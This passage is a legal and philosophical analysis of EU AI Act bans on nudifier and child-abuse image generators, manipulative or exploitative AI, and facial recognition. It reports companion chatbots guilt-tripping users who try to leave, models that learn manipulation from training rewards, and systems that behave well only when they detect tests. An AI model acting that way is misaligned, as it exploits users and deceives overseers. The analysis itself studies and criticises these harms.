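Paragraph 1a then limits when a provider or deployer breaks either ban. A provider does so if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A provider also does so if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks a ban only by using a system to make the material.

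| Situation | Sexual images of an adult (ba) | Child sexual abuse material (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| System built to make them | Banned unless it reliably secures the depicted person's consent | Banned |
| General image generator with adequate safeguards | Allowed | Allowed |
| General image generator that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | Banned | Banned |
| Deployer who sets out to make them | Banned without consent | Banned, apart from the "without right" defence |
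| Deployer who makes them by accident | Allowed | Allowed |

The AI Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers. If a teenager at home uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, that is therefore a matter for criminal law, and the Act mainly targets the company that supplied the tool.

### Risk management inside a ban

Suppose a general image generator receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for a nude of a real person who has not consented. The filters stop 99% of these, so ten images a day get through, or 3,650 a year. The provider closes each gap in the filters when someone reports it. If no other company does much better, the system is probably lawful. A nudifier that made only ten such images a year would be illegal, although the wrong done to each person is the same in both cases.

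For the general generator, point (ba) works much like the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Because of the second requirement, a company cannot excuse weak filters by pointing to equally weak ones elsewhere. But nobody has yet settled how much reduction is sufficient. The recital lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Koever notes that users can get round OpenAI's and Google's existing blocks.

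The usual moral distinction between doing a wrong and failing to prevent one explains fairly well why a law can describe these images as sexual violence and still tolerate some of them. The maker of a nudifier intends the violation, while the maker of a general image generator does not and can only be required to make a serious effort to stop other people's misuse. If a single image made a system illegal, hardly any capable image generator could remain on sale. Lawmakers are weighing how much prevention to require of the provider, and they can do so while holding that no benefit justifies the images themselves.

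The distinction is harder to apply to open models, which anyone can download and change. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written during the negotiations, argued that the ban should apply only to systems without adequate safeguards, and warned of side effects for open-source AI. The final text largely takes this approach. According to Koever, someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. This is fair to the original developer, but the authorities must then pursue many small operators instead of one large one.

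### Whose consent, and to what

In point (ba), consent determines whether there is a wrong at all, just as it distinguishes a gift from a theft, so it is more than an exception to the ban. A woman who uses AI to make nude pictures of herself and sells them does nothing the ban is meant to prevent.

The consent must come from the person in the picture. A user who ticks a box to say that a colleague has agreed hasn't proved that the colleague did. For systems built to make intimate images, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A site could, for example, require that person to appear live on camera, compare their face with the uploaded photograph and ask them to approve the particular edit. This check would largely limit the service to people making pictures of themselves, and nudifier sites would lose much of their current business.

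The recital also partly answers the question of who should have to prove consent. Semenzin, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, argued that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to prove that she never gave it. She is right, because someone who has consent can keep a record of it, but a victim has no record of not having agreed.

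Because consent must be specific, it is also difficult to sign away in advance. Suppose an actress's contract lets a studio generate any sexual image of her for ten years. She cannot know what she is agreeing to, so the clause probably does not count as specific or informed consent. She can approve images one at a time but cannot easily sell control over all of them, so even this ban contains a mild inalienability rule.

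The contract also raises the problem of pressure, because if most performers accept such edits, those who refuse may lose work, just as employees who refused emotion monitoring could lose their bonuses. The Act disregards consent in the workplace but accepts it here if it is freely given. The difference is defensible because an employer always has power over its staff, while most people who appear in sexual images have no such relationship with whoever made them. For the actress, though, much depends on how strictly the courts interpret "freely given".

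### The man who wanted to be thrown

In one French legal case, a man's consent did not settle whether others were violating his dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began appearing in "dwarf-tossing" events in 1991. Customers at discotheques threw him short distances onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayors of Morsang-sur-Orge and Aix-en-Provence banned the events, and Wackenheim went to court.

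He won at first. The court in Versailles held that even a degrading spectacle could not be banned without a specific local reason, and the court in Marseille held that the events did not offend human dignity. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned both rulings. It held that the events offended human dignity, that respect for dignity is part of public order, and that a mayor may therefore ban them even where they cause no disturbance. The company stopped organising them, and Wackenheim lost his work.

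He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". The Committee rejected the complaint in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). It found most of his claims inadmissible and ruled only on discrimination. It reasoned that the ban singled out people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban was necessary to protect public order, including human dignity. People often cite this decision as proof that dignity can override consent, but the French court, not the Committee, let dignity prevail over his consent.

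*“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency. But Wackenheim appealed to dignity as well. The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword offer a better description in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), where they distinguish two conceptions of dignity:

- *Dignity as empowerment* is a person's control over their own life and body. Others violate it when they act on someone without that person's agreement.
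- *Dignity as constraint* limits what people may choose, even for themselves. Someone can violate it by consenting to degrading treatment.

Wackenheim relied on the first idea and the Council of State on the second. Both ideas have roots in Kant, who opposed using people merely as means but also believed that everyone has duties to themselves.

The constraint conception is hard to defend if it protects only Wackenheim, since he lost his living to protect a dignity he did not think was in danger. France's appeal to the wider community was a better argument. If spectators learn to see people with dwarfism as things to throw, others with the condition, who never agreed to the events, may suffer for it. But that is a claim about harm to third parties, and the Committee's decision contains no evidence for it. Wackenheim's lawyer also asked whether mayors were now to be censors of public morality,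 which is a fair question because the principle has no obvious limit.

### Which dignity the image ban protects

Point (ba) mainly protects dignity as empowerment. Recital 11 lists victims' dignity with their autonomy, integrity and private life, and explicit consent makes the images lawful. A legislator who followed the Council of State would have asked whether AI-made sexual images are degrading in themselves, and might have banned them even for people who wanted them. It would be hard to apply that reasoning to AI-made images without also applying it to ordinary pornography.

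The ban covers only realistic material, so control over one's own image does not fully explain it. A sexual cartoon of a politician also uses her likeness without her agreement, yet the Act permits it. The limit leaves room for satire and art, and it fits the particular harm of a fake that looks like a photograph. Viewers may believe it, and even those who know it is fake see what looks like the person's body, so a label saying "made by AI" would not repair the wrong. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, likewise called removing such images afterwards, or being transparent about them, "not nearly enough".

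### Images of children who do not exist

Point (bb) needs a different justification when the child in an image does not exist. If someone alters a photograph of a real child, that child is a victim under either conception of dignity. A wholly synthetic image does not violate any particular child's control over their own body, so dignity as empowerment gives only an indirect reason to condemn it, for example if the developers trained the model on photographs of real abuse.

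In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography, partly because making such images involved no crime against a real child. The Court also found the link between the images and later abuse too indirect to justify the ban, and suggested that fakes indistinguishable from real photographs might drive the real ones out of the market.

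The EU argues in recital 11 that such material risks "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating" sexual violence against children. This empirical claim is plausible, but the recital cites no figures for it. The difficulty of detecting real abuse is a firmer reason for a ban. If synthetic images were legal and looked real, anyone caught with photographs of actual abuse could claim that software had made them, and investigators could waste time searching for children who do not exist. The US court did not accept that difficulty as a reason to ban lawful speech, but the difficulty is far greater now that anyone can produce convincing fakes in large numbers.

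Dignity as constraint condemns the images more directly, because they present children as sexual objects whether or not a particular child is involved. A ban on these grounds is easier to defend than the ban on Wackenheim's work. People with dwarfism can speak for themselves and disagree about what degrades them, as Wackenheim did, whereas children cannot validly agree to be sexualised, so banning the images overrides no child's considered choice. A critic could still ask why the same reasoning would not forbid a novel that describes abuse. Defenders of the ban have a stronger case if they combine the dignity argument with the practical reasons, which explain why the law concentrates on realistic images.

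### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban took effect, Mantzarlis reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Only one, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

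Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid violating a real person. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. This does not prove a breach, because point (ba) protects only identifiable people, but it suggests that the sites do little to check whom a picture shows. Their main precautions seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

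The week before, 81 MEPs had written to the Commission demanding active enforcement from the first day instead of waiting for complaints. They worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Austria had not named an authority to supervise it, although the deadline passed in August 2025, according to a press release from the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). In Belgium, the telecommunications regulator will probably take on the job, but parliament has not passed the necessary law or set a date for a vote, The Brussels Times reported.

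These gaps matter more for small nudifiers than for systems like Grok. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so it would probably handle a new scandal on X. People can also enforce the ban directly in court, even in a country without an authority. But a small site may have little to fear from a fine. Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the maximum for small companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so a nudifier with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

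Pressure on larger companies may therefore achieve more. Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on firms such as Google and Cloudflare, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. On the first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the two bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

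### Benefits, safeguards and consent compared

Neither artistic value nor profit lifts the ban on sexual images of adults. Doctors may generate an intimate image to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, such as someone unconscious after an accident, but this benefits the patient and does not sacrifice her interests for anyone else's. The ban on child abuse material does have an exception that benefits others, because police and testers may generate it if national law allows. If every such image violated a dignity that nothing may outweigh, even the police could not make one. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that an image made to catch an abuser does not treat children as sexual objects the way an abuser's image does. But the exception is easier to explain if the ban aims to protect children from harm.

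Under both bans, whether a general image generator is prohibited depends on its safeguards. A system built to undress people in images is exempt only if it reliably checks that the person depicted has consented. No safeguard exempts a system built to make child abuse material.

An adult can consent to a sexual image of herself as she is now, but she cannot authorise a system to make one from photographs of her own childhood, even though she is competent and the photographs are hers. The ban protects other children as well as her control over her own image. Such an image could contribute to the abuse of those children, and she has no authority to accept that risk for them.

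## Manipulation, exploitation and the requirement of significant harm

The first two bans on the AI Act's list cover AI systems that manipulate or deceive people (Article 5(1)(a)) and systems that exploit people's age, disability or circumstances (Article 5(1)(b)). Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can therefore manipulate its users without breaking either ban, as long as its system doesn't cause significant harm and isn't reasonably likely to. The ban on sexual deepfakes, by contrast, applies even if an image does its victim no measurable damage.

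### What the two bans require

Both bans cover selling an AI system as well as using one. A system falls under a ban only if it meets every condition in that ban's column.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
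| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide what they otherwise would not have | Materially distorts it |
| Result | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm to that person or another person, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The Future of Privacy Forum also counts a causal link as a condition. The technique must plausibly have changed the behaviour, and that change must plausibly lead to the harm.

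The Act does not define the techniques, but the European Commission gives examples. A *subliminal* technique works below awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. A *manipulative* one undermines free choice, usually by exploiting a bias or weakness, as when background sounds make users anxious. A *deceptive* one relies on false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. The Commission also counts a system as deceptive if it learns to recognise tests and behaves well only during them.

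The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A chatbot may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative replies earned better ratings during training. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider can avoid the ban by taking appropriate measures to prevent harm.

Article 5(1)(b) covers fewer people than the word "vulnerability" suggests. A "specific social or economic situation" means something like extreme poverty, heavy debt, migration status or belonging to an ethnic minority. Loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience it. For the people the Article covers, a violation is easier to prove, since there is no need to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that their vulnerability already reduces that ability.

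The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission decides case by case whether the harm is significant, considering its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Bruises normally don't qualify, but a harm that is minor for an adult may be significant for a child.

### Why manipulation can be wrong without harm

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses a definition of manipulation with four necessary conditions. The manipulator acts intentionally, hides what they are doing, exploits some vulnerability, and uses another person's decision-making for their own ends. A shop assistant who points out to a customer that a coat is warm is persuading her. If he falsely says that someone else is coming back for it in ten minutes, he is exploiting her fear of missing out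 to make a sale.

Harm is not among the four conditions. The customer may have paid a fair price and may love the coat, but she still has a complaint, because the assistant chose the outcome himself and used her judgement as a means to it instead of giving her reasons and letting her weigh them. The European Commission similarly says that the bans should stop systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

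Requiring secrecy makes the definition of manipulation too narrow. A father can make his daughter feel guilty by telling her to go out and enjoy herself while he sits at home alone. He hides nothing, and she may know exactly what he is doing and stay anyway. The European Commission's *Recital 29* covers this kind of pressure because it includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

Harmless manipulation is common. People flatter their friends, and parents trick toddlers into eating vegetables. The wrong in such cases is often slight, and a good purpose can outweigh it, so the law has reason to leave most manipulation alone. A sceptic could go further and say that harmless manipulation is too common to matter, but these examples don't show that the coat buyer has nothing to complain about.

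### A teenager who wants to log off

A hypothetical 15-year-old has fallen out with her friends and talks to a companion chatbot every evening. At eleven she types that she has to sleep. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and that nobody at school understands her as it does. She stays for another 40 minutes. This happens five nights a week for ten weeks, and she loses about 33 hours of sleep. Her marks fall, and she stops answering the one friend who still writes to her.

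The company sells the app in the EU, so the Act applies. The chatbot's reply plays on guilt and on her fear of being alone, which makes it a manipulative technique whether the developers wrote it or the model learned that such replies keep users talking. Article 5(1)(b) protects her because of her age. An equally lonely man of 30 would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) unless he had a disability or was in one of the social or economic situations that Article 5(1)(b) covers.

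She had decided to sleep and then stayed up, so the reply changed her behaviour. Under Article 5(1)(a), the company could argue that she made an informed decision because she knew how late it was and what a short night would do to her, but that argument would not help it under Article 5(1)(b).

Harm is harder to establish, because losing forty minutes of sleep in one night is trivial and no night is much worse than another. But recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission lists lost sleep, dependence and poor social development among the serious effects of addictive design on children. Ten weeks of this would probably count as significant harm, and there would be little doubt if she began to harm herself.

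The company's best defence is that the app did not cause the harm, because she was unhappy before she installed it. The Commission does not hold providers responsible for outside events they could not foresee, such as trouble in a user's private life. This chatbot's replies used what she had said about school, so the company can hardly call her distress unforeseeable. It could still blame the quarrel for her falling marks, and a regulator would struggle to disprove that.

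### What happens when users say goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how companion chatbots on six of the most-downloaded apps responded to 1,200 real farewells. Chatbots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of the conversations in which users said they were leaving, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Some appealed to guilt, some hinted that the user was about to miss something, and some wrote as if they were holding the user back. Harvard's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) calls such messages a "relational dark pattern", adapting the term for interfaces that trick or pressure users.

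Four experiments with 3,300 US adults then tested the tactics. In controlled chats, manipulative replies to a goodbye made people stay longer and write more, in some cases 14 times as much as they otherwise would have. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. In the last experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

This is good evidence that the tactics distort behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they cause harm. Participants did something they would not otherwise have done and did not enjoy it more. However, the figure of 14 is the largest effect, and people usually write very little after saying goodbye, so it may amount to a few extra messages. The participants were also adults, who may find it easier to leave than a distressed teenager. A single farewell of this kind is plainly manipulative but would almost certainly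 not break Article 5.

### Satz's four marks of a noxious market

A companion app is also a market, in which users pay for company with subscriptions or with their attention. The philosopher Debra Satz has a theory of when a market becomes unacceptable. In *Noxious Markets* (2010), a chapter of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, she asks why trade in kidneys, child labour or toxic waste troubles even people who like markets. Walzer would look to the meaning of the goods. Satz looks at the people who trade and at what the trade does to them, and she identifies four marks of a noxious market:

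- *Weak agency*: people know too little about what they are agreeing to, or someone else trades on their behalf.
- *Vulnerability*: one side needs the exchange far more than the other, often because of poverty or because there are few sellers.
- *Extreme harm to individuals*: the market leaves someone without a basic minimum of welfare, or of say over their own life.
- *Extreme harm to society*: the market undermines people's ability to deal with each other as equals, for example by making some of them servile.

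The marks correspond fairly closely to the elements of the two bans, and each suggests a remedy short of a ban.

| Mark | The teenager's case | Nearest element of the bans | A remedy short of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | She does not realise that the replies keep her online for the company's benefit | Manipulative technique and impaired decision | Clear information for her and her parents |
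| Vulnerability | She has nobody else to talk to | Vulnerability due to age, but not loneliness | A school counsellor or youth club |
| Extreme harm to individuals | Lost sleep and isolation | Significant harm | A night-time cut-off |
| Extreme harm to society | Many children learn about friendship from a product that profits from their attention | Harm to groups | Design rules for all children's apps |

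The match is loosest for harm to society. The European Commission takes wider social effects into account, but says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. Satz would give social effects more weight. She points out that some markets shape the people in them, whereas a market in apples does not change the apples. The Commission similarly worries that chatbots that simulate emotions may distort children's understanding of human relationships. That could be a serious loss even if no particular child became ill.

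For Satz, one mark alone can make a market noxious, whereas the Act requires a bad result as well as a bad technique or an exploited vulnerability. She finds some markets troubling even without serious harm, including those that target young children or rely on deception. By her standard, an app that deceives its users harmlessly may be noxious, although neither ban would apply to it.

### Remedies other than a ban

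Satz does not conclude that governments should ban every noxious market. One of the markets she discusses is safety on the *Titanic*, where some passengers' tickets did not guarantee a place in a lifeboat. These passengers had heard that the ship was unsinkable, and many drowned, so the market combined weak agency with extreme harm. If all the passengers had understood the danger and could have afforded a first-class ticket, most of her objections would disappear. She would still require minimum safety for everyone, because otherwise employers could make their staff travel without lifeboats.

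The right remedy therefore depends on what is wrong with the market. Better information addresses weak agency, and money or alternative sources of the good address vulnerability. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, warns that a ban often leaves the underlying problem in place and drives the trade underground, as with kidneys. Radin's double bind is a similar problem, in that a ban leaves desperate people just as poor. Satz would reserve bans mainly for markets that would be incompatible with equal citizenship however much conditions improved, such as those in votes or bonded labour.

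A lonely adult might be much safer with an app that disclosed its tactics and let him take his conversations to a competitor. At present, if he is attached to one chatbot's personality, only one company can supply it, and that gives the company a great deal of power over him. But disclosure alone may not be enough, because many participants in the Harvard experiments recognised the manipulation and still replied, some because it made them angry. Recognising manipulation may help more later, when users decide whether to keep the app.

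These remedies work less well for children. A 15-year-old's judgement improves mainly with age, and a label on the app will not speed this up. Satz's theory therefore supports a lasting ban on exploiting children much better than it supports a lasting ban on manipulating adults.

### Whether these bans are risk regulation

Under Articles 5(1)(a) and (b), the harm must be "reasonably likely" and "significant", which sets a threshold for both its probability and its severity. The Commission also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. An Article 9 risk assessment addresses much the same questions. Gasiola and colleagues see all of Article 5 as the result of weighing, and their account fits these two bans better than any other on the list.

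The high-risk rules accept some residual risk after a company has done what it can, but the ban applies to a system that remains likely to cause significant harm, however thoroughly the company has documented it. A text-based companion app is not normally a high-risk system, so if it manipulates people without causing significant harm, the Act requires little more than telling them that they are talking to a machine.

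Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the harm requirement in the 2021 draft created loopholes, because harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. They compared this with domestic abuse law, which increasingly looks at a pattern of control instead of isolated assaults. The final text addresses part of their criticism by covering unintended effects and harm to groups, and its recital mentions accumulated harm. But it requires *significant* harm, while the draft required only "physical or psychological harm", so the bans became weaker in that respect.

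The significant harm requirement makes it hard to apply the ban to small losses spread over many people. Suppose a travel app secretly detects when customers are anxious and charges them €20 more. The Commission describes hidden emotion recognition of this kind as manipulation. If a million customers pay, the company gains €20 million, but €20 is not a significant harm to most of them, so the ban probably does not apply.

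Other laws can fill some of these gaps. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without any threshold of significant harm, and the Digital Services Act forbids manipulative design on online platforms. But consumer law concerns economic behaviour, so it applies more readily to the travel app than to a chatbot that merely keeps a teenager talking.

The European Commission says the bans protect autonomy and dignity, but a harm requirement is an odd way to protect either. If manipulation is wrong because it treats people as tools, it is wrong whether or not it harms them. Perhaps the harm requirement only identifies the cases serious enough for the Act's highest fines. Similarly, a lie can wrong someone without harming them, but courts generally treat it as fraud only if money or property is at stake. On this view, the bans can still be based on dignity even though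 they are written as risk regulation.

### Advertising, nudges and phishing tests

Supporters of the harm requirement argue that without it, the bans would cover ordinary advertising and useful attempts to change people's behaviour. The European Commission's examples support this argument fairly well. Companies teach staff to spot phishing by sending them fake emails that exploit haste and trust. A therapeutic chatbot might use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Both deliberately influence people in ways they do not notice, but remain lawful because they are unlikely to do significant harm.

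Advertising is a weaker example, because the bans would not cover most of it. An open advertisement for shoes does not appreciably impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision, and recital 29 says that common, lawful commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves. Advertising by a chatbot is a less clear case. EU Law Analysis (2025) asks when advertising in ChatGPT exploits a psychological vulnerability, given that users confide in such systems without realising that companies use their data commercially. For example, someone who has just described months of insomnia may mistake a sponsored mattress recommendation for a friend's advice.

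Lawmakers could also protect useful manipulation by listing exceptions, as they did for emotion recognition, and drop the harm requirement for everything else. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to another alternative in Canadian privacy law, which lets companies use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Few reasonable people would approve of an app that makes a child feel guilty for going to bed, so a regulator could find it inappropriate without measuring the child's loss of sleep. The drawback is uncertainty, since companies would face very large fines and reasonable people sometimes disagree about what is appropriate.

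A narrower reform would drop the harm requirement only for systems that pressure children to stay when they want to leave. Regulators could then stop an app from making children feel guilty about leaving, without waiting until a child had lost ten weeks of sleep. A maths app could still use praise and rewards to keep pupils practising, which a general rule against influencing children would prohibit.

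### What benefits, safeguards and consent change

Neither ban has an exception for benefits, but benefits affect what counts as significant harm. The Commission accepts the discomfort of the smokers in its example because the long-term gain to their own health outweighs it. Nothing in the example suggests that a company could justify one user's breakdown by the pleasure its app gives to others.

Safeguards can take a system outside the bans. If the companion chatbot said good night and closed the conversation at eleven, the company would have removed both the technique and most of the harm.

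Consent can also remove the manipulation. The Commission would allow software that teaches a language through subliminal techniques if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them, and allows similar methods in medical treatment with the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. Neuwirth and Migliorini, in *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration*, doubt that consent can replace a ban, because people routinely give up their privacy for trivial reasons such as convenience. Their objection is convincing when consent means accepting an app's terms of service, but less so when an adult asks for the influence itself, for example by telling a study app to make her feel guilty whenever she tries to stop early.

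## Live facial recognition in public and the case for fixed rules

Live facial recognition cameras compare every passing face with a list of people the police are looking for, without the consent of the people scanned. The EU AI Act forbids the police to do this, with a few exceptions. Some American cities have gone further and banned all police use of facial recognition. They chose a *bright-line rule*, which forbids a whole class of acts, including harmless ones, because judging them one by one would go wrong too often. The Act's bans on manipulation instead require a regulator to decide in each case whether the harm is significant.

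### Three biometric bans

Three of the Act's bans concern biometric data, such as the facial measurements that software uses to recognise someone. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026 without weakening any of them. The table is based on the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Point in Article 5(1) | What it forbids | Does it cover selling? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
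| (e) | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | Yes | None |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Yes | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; sorting biometric data in law enforcement |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement | No, only use | Three purposes, with prior approval |

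An obvious target of the scraping ban is a company like Clearview AI. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Clearview processes the faces of billions of people without their consent to help police identify suspects. The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, such as collecting every face on a social network to build a recognition database, so collecting photographs of one missing person does not break it. One objection in the recitals is that scraping adds to "the feeling of mass surveillance" (Council of the European Union, 2024). Banning such databases also guards against theft, because rules about who may search a database are no help once someone steals it, and people cannot change their faces. EFF reports that thieves took the face images of about 184,000 travellers from a contractor of the US border agency.

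The ban on inferring sensitive traits would stop a company from selling software that scans people outside a union meeting and guesses their politics. Greater accuracy would not make such software safer, because in a country that persecutes gay men, a correct guess is at least as dangerous as a wrong one. The exception for datasets is useful because developers must label pictures by skin colour to test whether their software recognises dark-skinned people as well as light-skinned people. The exception for law enforcement is vaguer. The recital's example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which suggests a narrow reading, but a police force could argue for a wider one from the Article's wording.

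### When the police may scan a crowd

Point (h) allows live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

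Suppose the police want to use live facial recognition to look for an abducted nine-year-old girl at a city's main railway station. Their country must first have passed a law that permits live identification for this purpose. Each member state may permit all, some or none of the three purposes the Act allows. The police must also have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database.

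The police then apply to a judge, or to an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The judge must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and must keep its duration, area and targets to the strict minimum. To decide this, the judge weighs the harm to the girl if the police do not use the system against the effects on everyone who walks through the station. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and no one may make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. The police must also report each use to two supervisory authorities.

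In an emergency, the police may start scanning before they have approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

Recital 33 justifies these exceptions on the ground that the public interest "outweighs the risks", so point (h) resembles a licensing scheme for the police more than a categorical ban. The ban also has large gaps. It does not apply if officers run the station's recordings through the same software the next day. That counts as a high-risk use, but the duties for such uses do not apply yet. The ban also does not cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, although EU data protection law usually forbids this. Special treaty arrangements exempt Ireland and Denmark from point (h).

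Recital 32 of the EU AI Act gives three reasons for restricting live scanning. It can invade the privacy of a large part of the population and discourage people from joining demonstrations, its errors can discriminate, and officers have little time to check a result before acting. The second reason has become weaker, since London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, although eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Greater accuracy does not address the concern about demonstrations, because a protester who fears being on a police list has more to fear from a system that recognises her correctly.

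### What happened to the American bans

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance does not apply to businesses or residents. It covers recorded images as well as live scanning, and it does not list crimes for which the police may use the technology. EFF campaigned for similar laws in Berkeley, Oakland, Boston, Brookline, Somerville and Portland, Oregon. Portland also banned private use in places open to the public, such as shops and cafés.

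San Francisco's rule soon affected city employees' phones, which could unlock by recognising their owner's face. In December 2019 the city had to amend the ordinance so that departments could go on buying these phones, though employees still had to leave the feature switched off. Bright-line rules typically restrict some harmless uses like this one, and in this case the inconvenience was small.

Police evasion of the bans was a bigger problem. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had asked neighbouring police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. A city cannot easily prevent this unless it also bars its police from using results from elsewhere and checks that they comply.

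Several other restrictions did not last. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras ended at the start of 2023. Virginia stopped most local police forces from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 to let officers request searches in violent crime cases. The Post then found that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, which even the relaxed rules did not allow. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025.

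Meanwhile, police use has grown. City bans do not bind federal agents, and in 2025 US immigration officers began using a phone app to identify people by their faces in the street. London's police moved from trials to regular live scanning in 2020 and put up their first permanent cameras in 2025. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

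### Whether anyone can consent to facial surveillance

In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance. They therefore reject scanning only people who agree as an alternative to a ban. They build on the legal scholar Nancy Kim's book *Consentability*, which examines the limits of consent in light of how people actually make decisions.

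Selinger and Hartzog argue in part that consent means little if people do not understand the risks, and they call the risks of facial surveillance "impossibly opaque". A woman who lets her gym scan her face at the door cannot know who will own the gym in ten years or what software will be able to infer from the scan by then. Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* notes that even Hartzog clicks "I Agree" without reading the terms.

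This is a good objection to tick-boxes, but on its own it would rule out too much. Volunteers in a drug trial cannot know all the long-term risks either, but the law accepts their consent if researchers explain the uncertainty and let them withdraw. A law could similarly require the gym to delete the woman's scan when she leaves and forbid it to share the data, so she would know much better what she was agreeing to.

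They also argue that each person who agrees to facial recognition makes it easier to identify the people who refuse. Hartzog points out that people rely on *obscurity*, the protection they get when information about them is hard to find. Someone who would never complain about their boss in a small office might do so in a crowded restaurant, where the boss is unlikely to hear.

Suppose 100 people work in a building, and a lobby camera records one of them handing documents to a journalist. The company's security officer knows none of them by sight. If nobody has registered their face, it could be any of the 100. If 90 have registered so that they can enter faster, and the software finds no match, only ten people are left. If 99 have registered and the software again finds no match, the officer knows who it was, even though that person never agreed to register. Unlike the employer in the call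 centre, who drew conclusions from the likely reasons for a refusal, the officer only has to eliminate names.

Facial recognition based on consent works only if someone has a list of everyone who might be present. On a busy street, a person who refuses is one of millions who might walk past. The software also cannot tell whether a passer-by has registered without first scanning their face, so a public system based on consent would scan people who had refused, even if it deleted their data a second later.

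The collective argument is convincing for cameras that watch public places but weak for a phone that compares its owner's face with a template stored on the phone, because the phone identifies nobody else. Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical of consent even there, but to justify banning such small uses they need to argue that those uses lead to harm.

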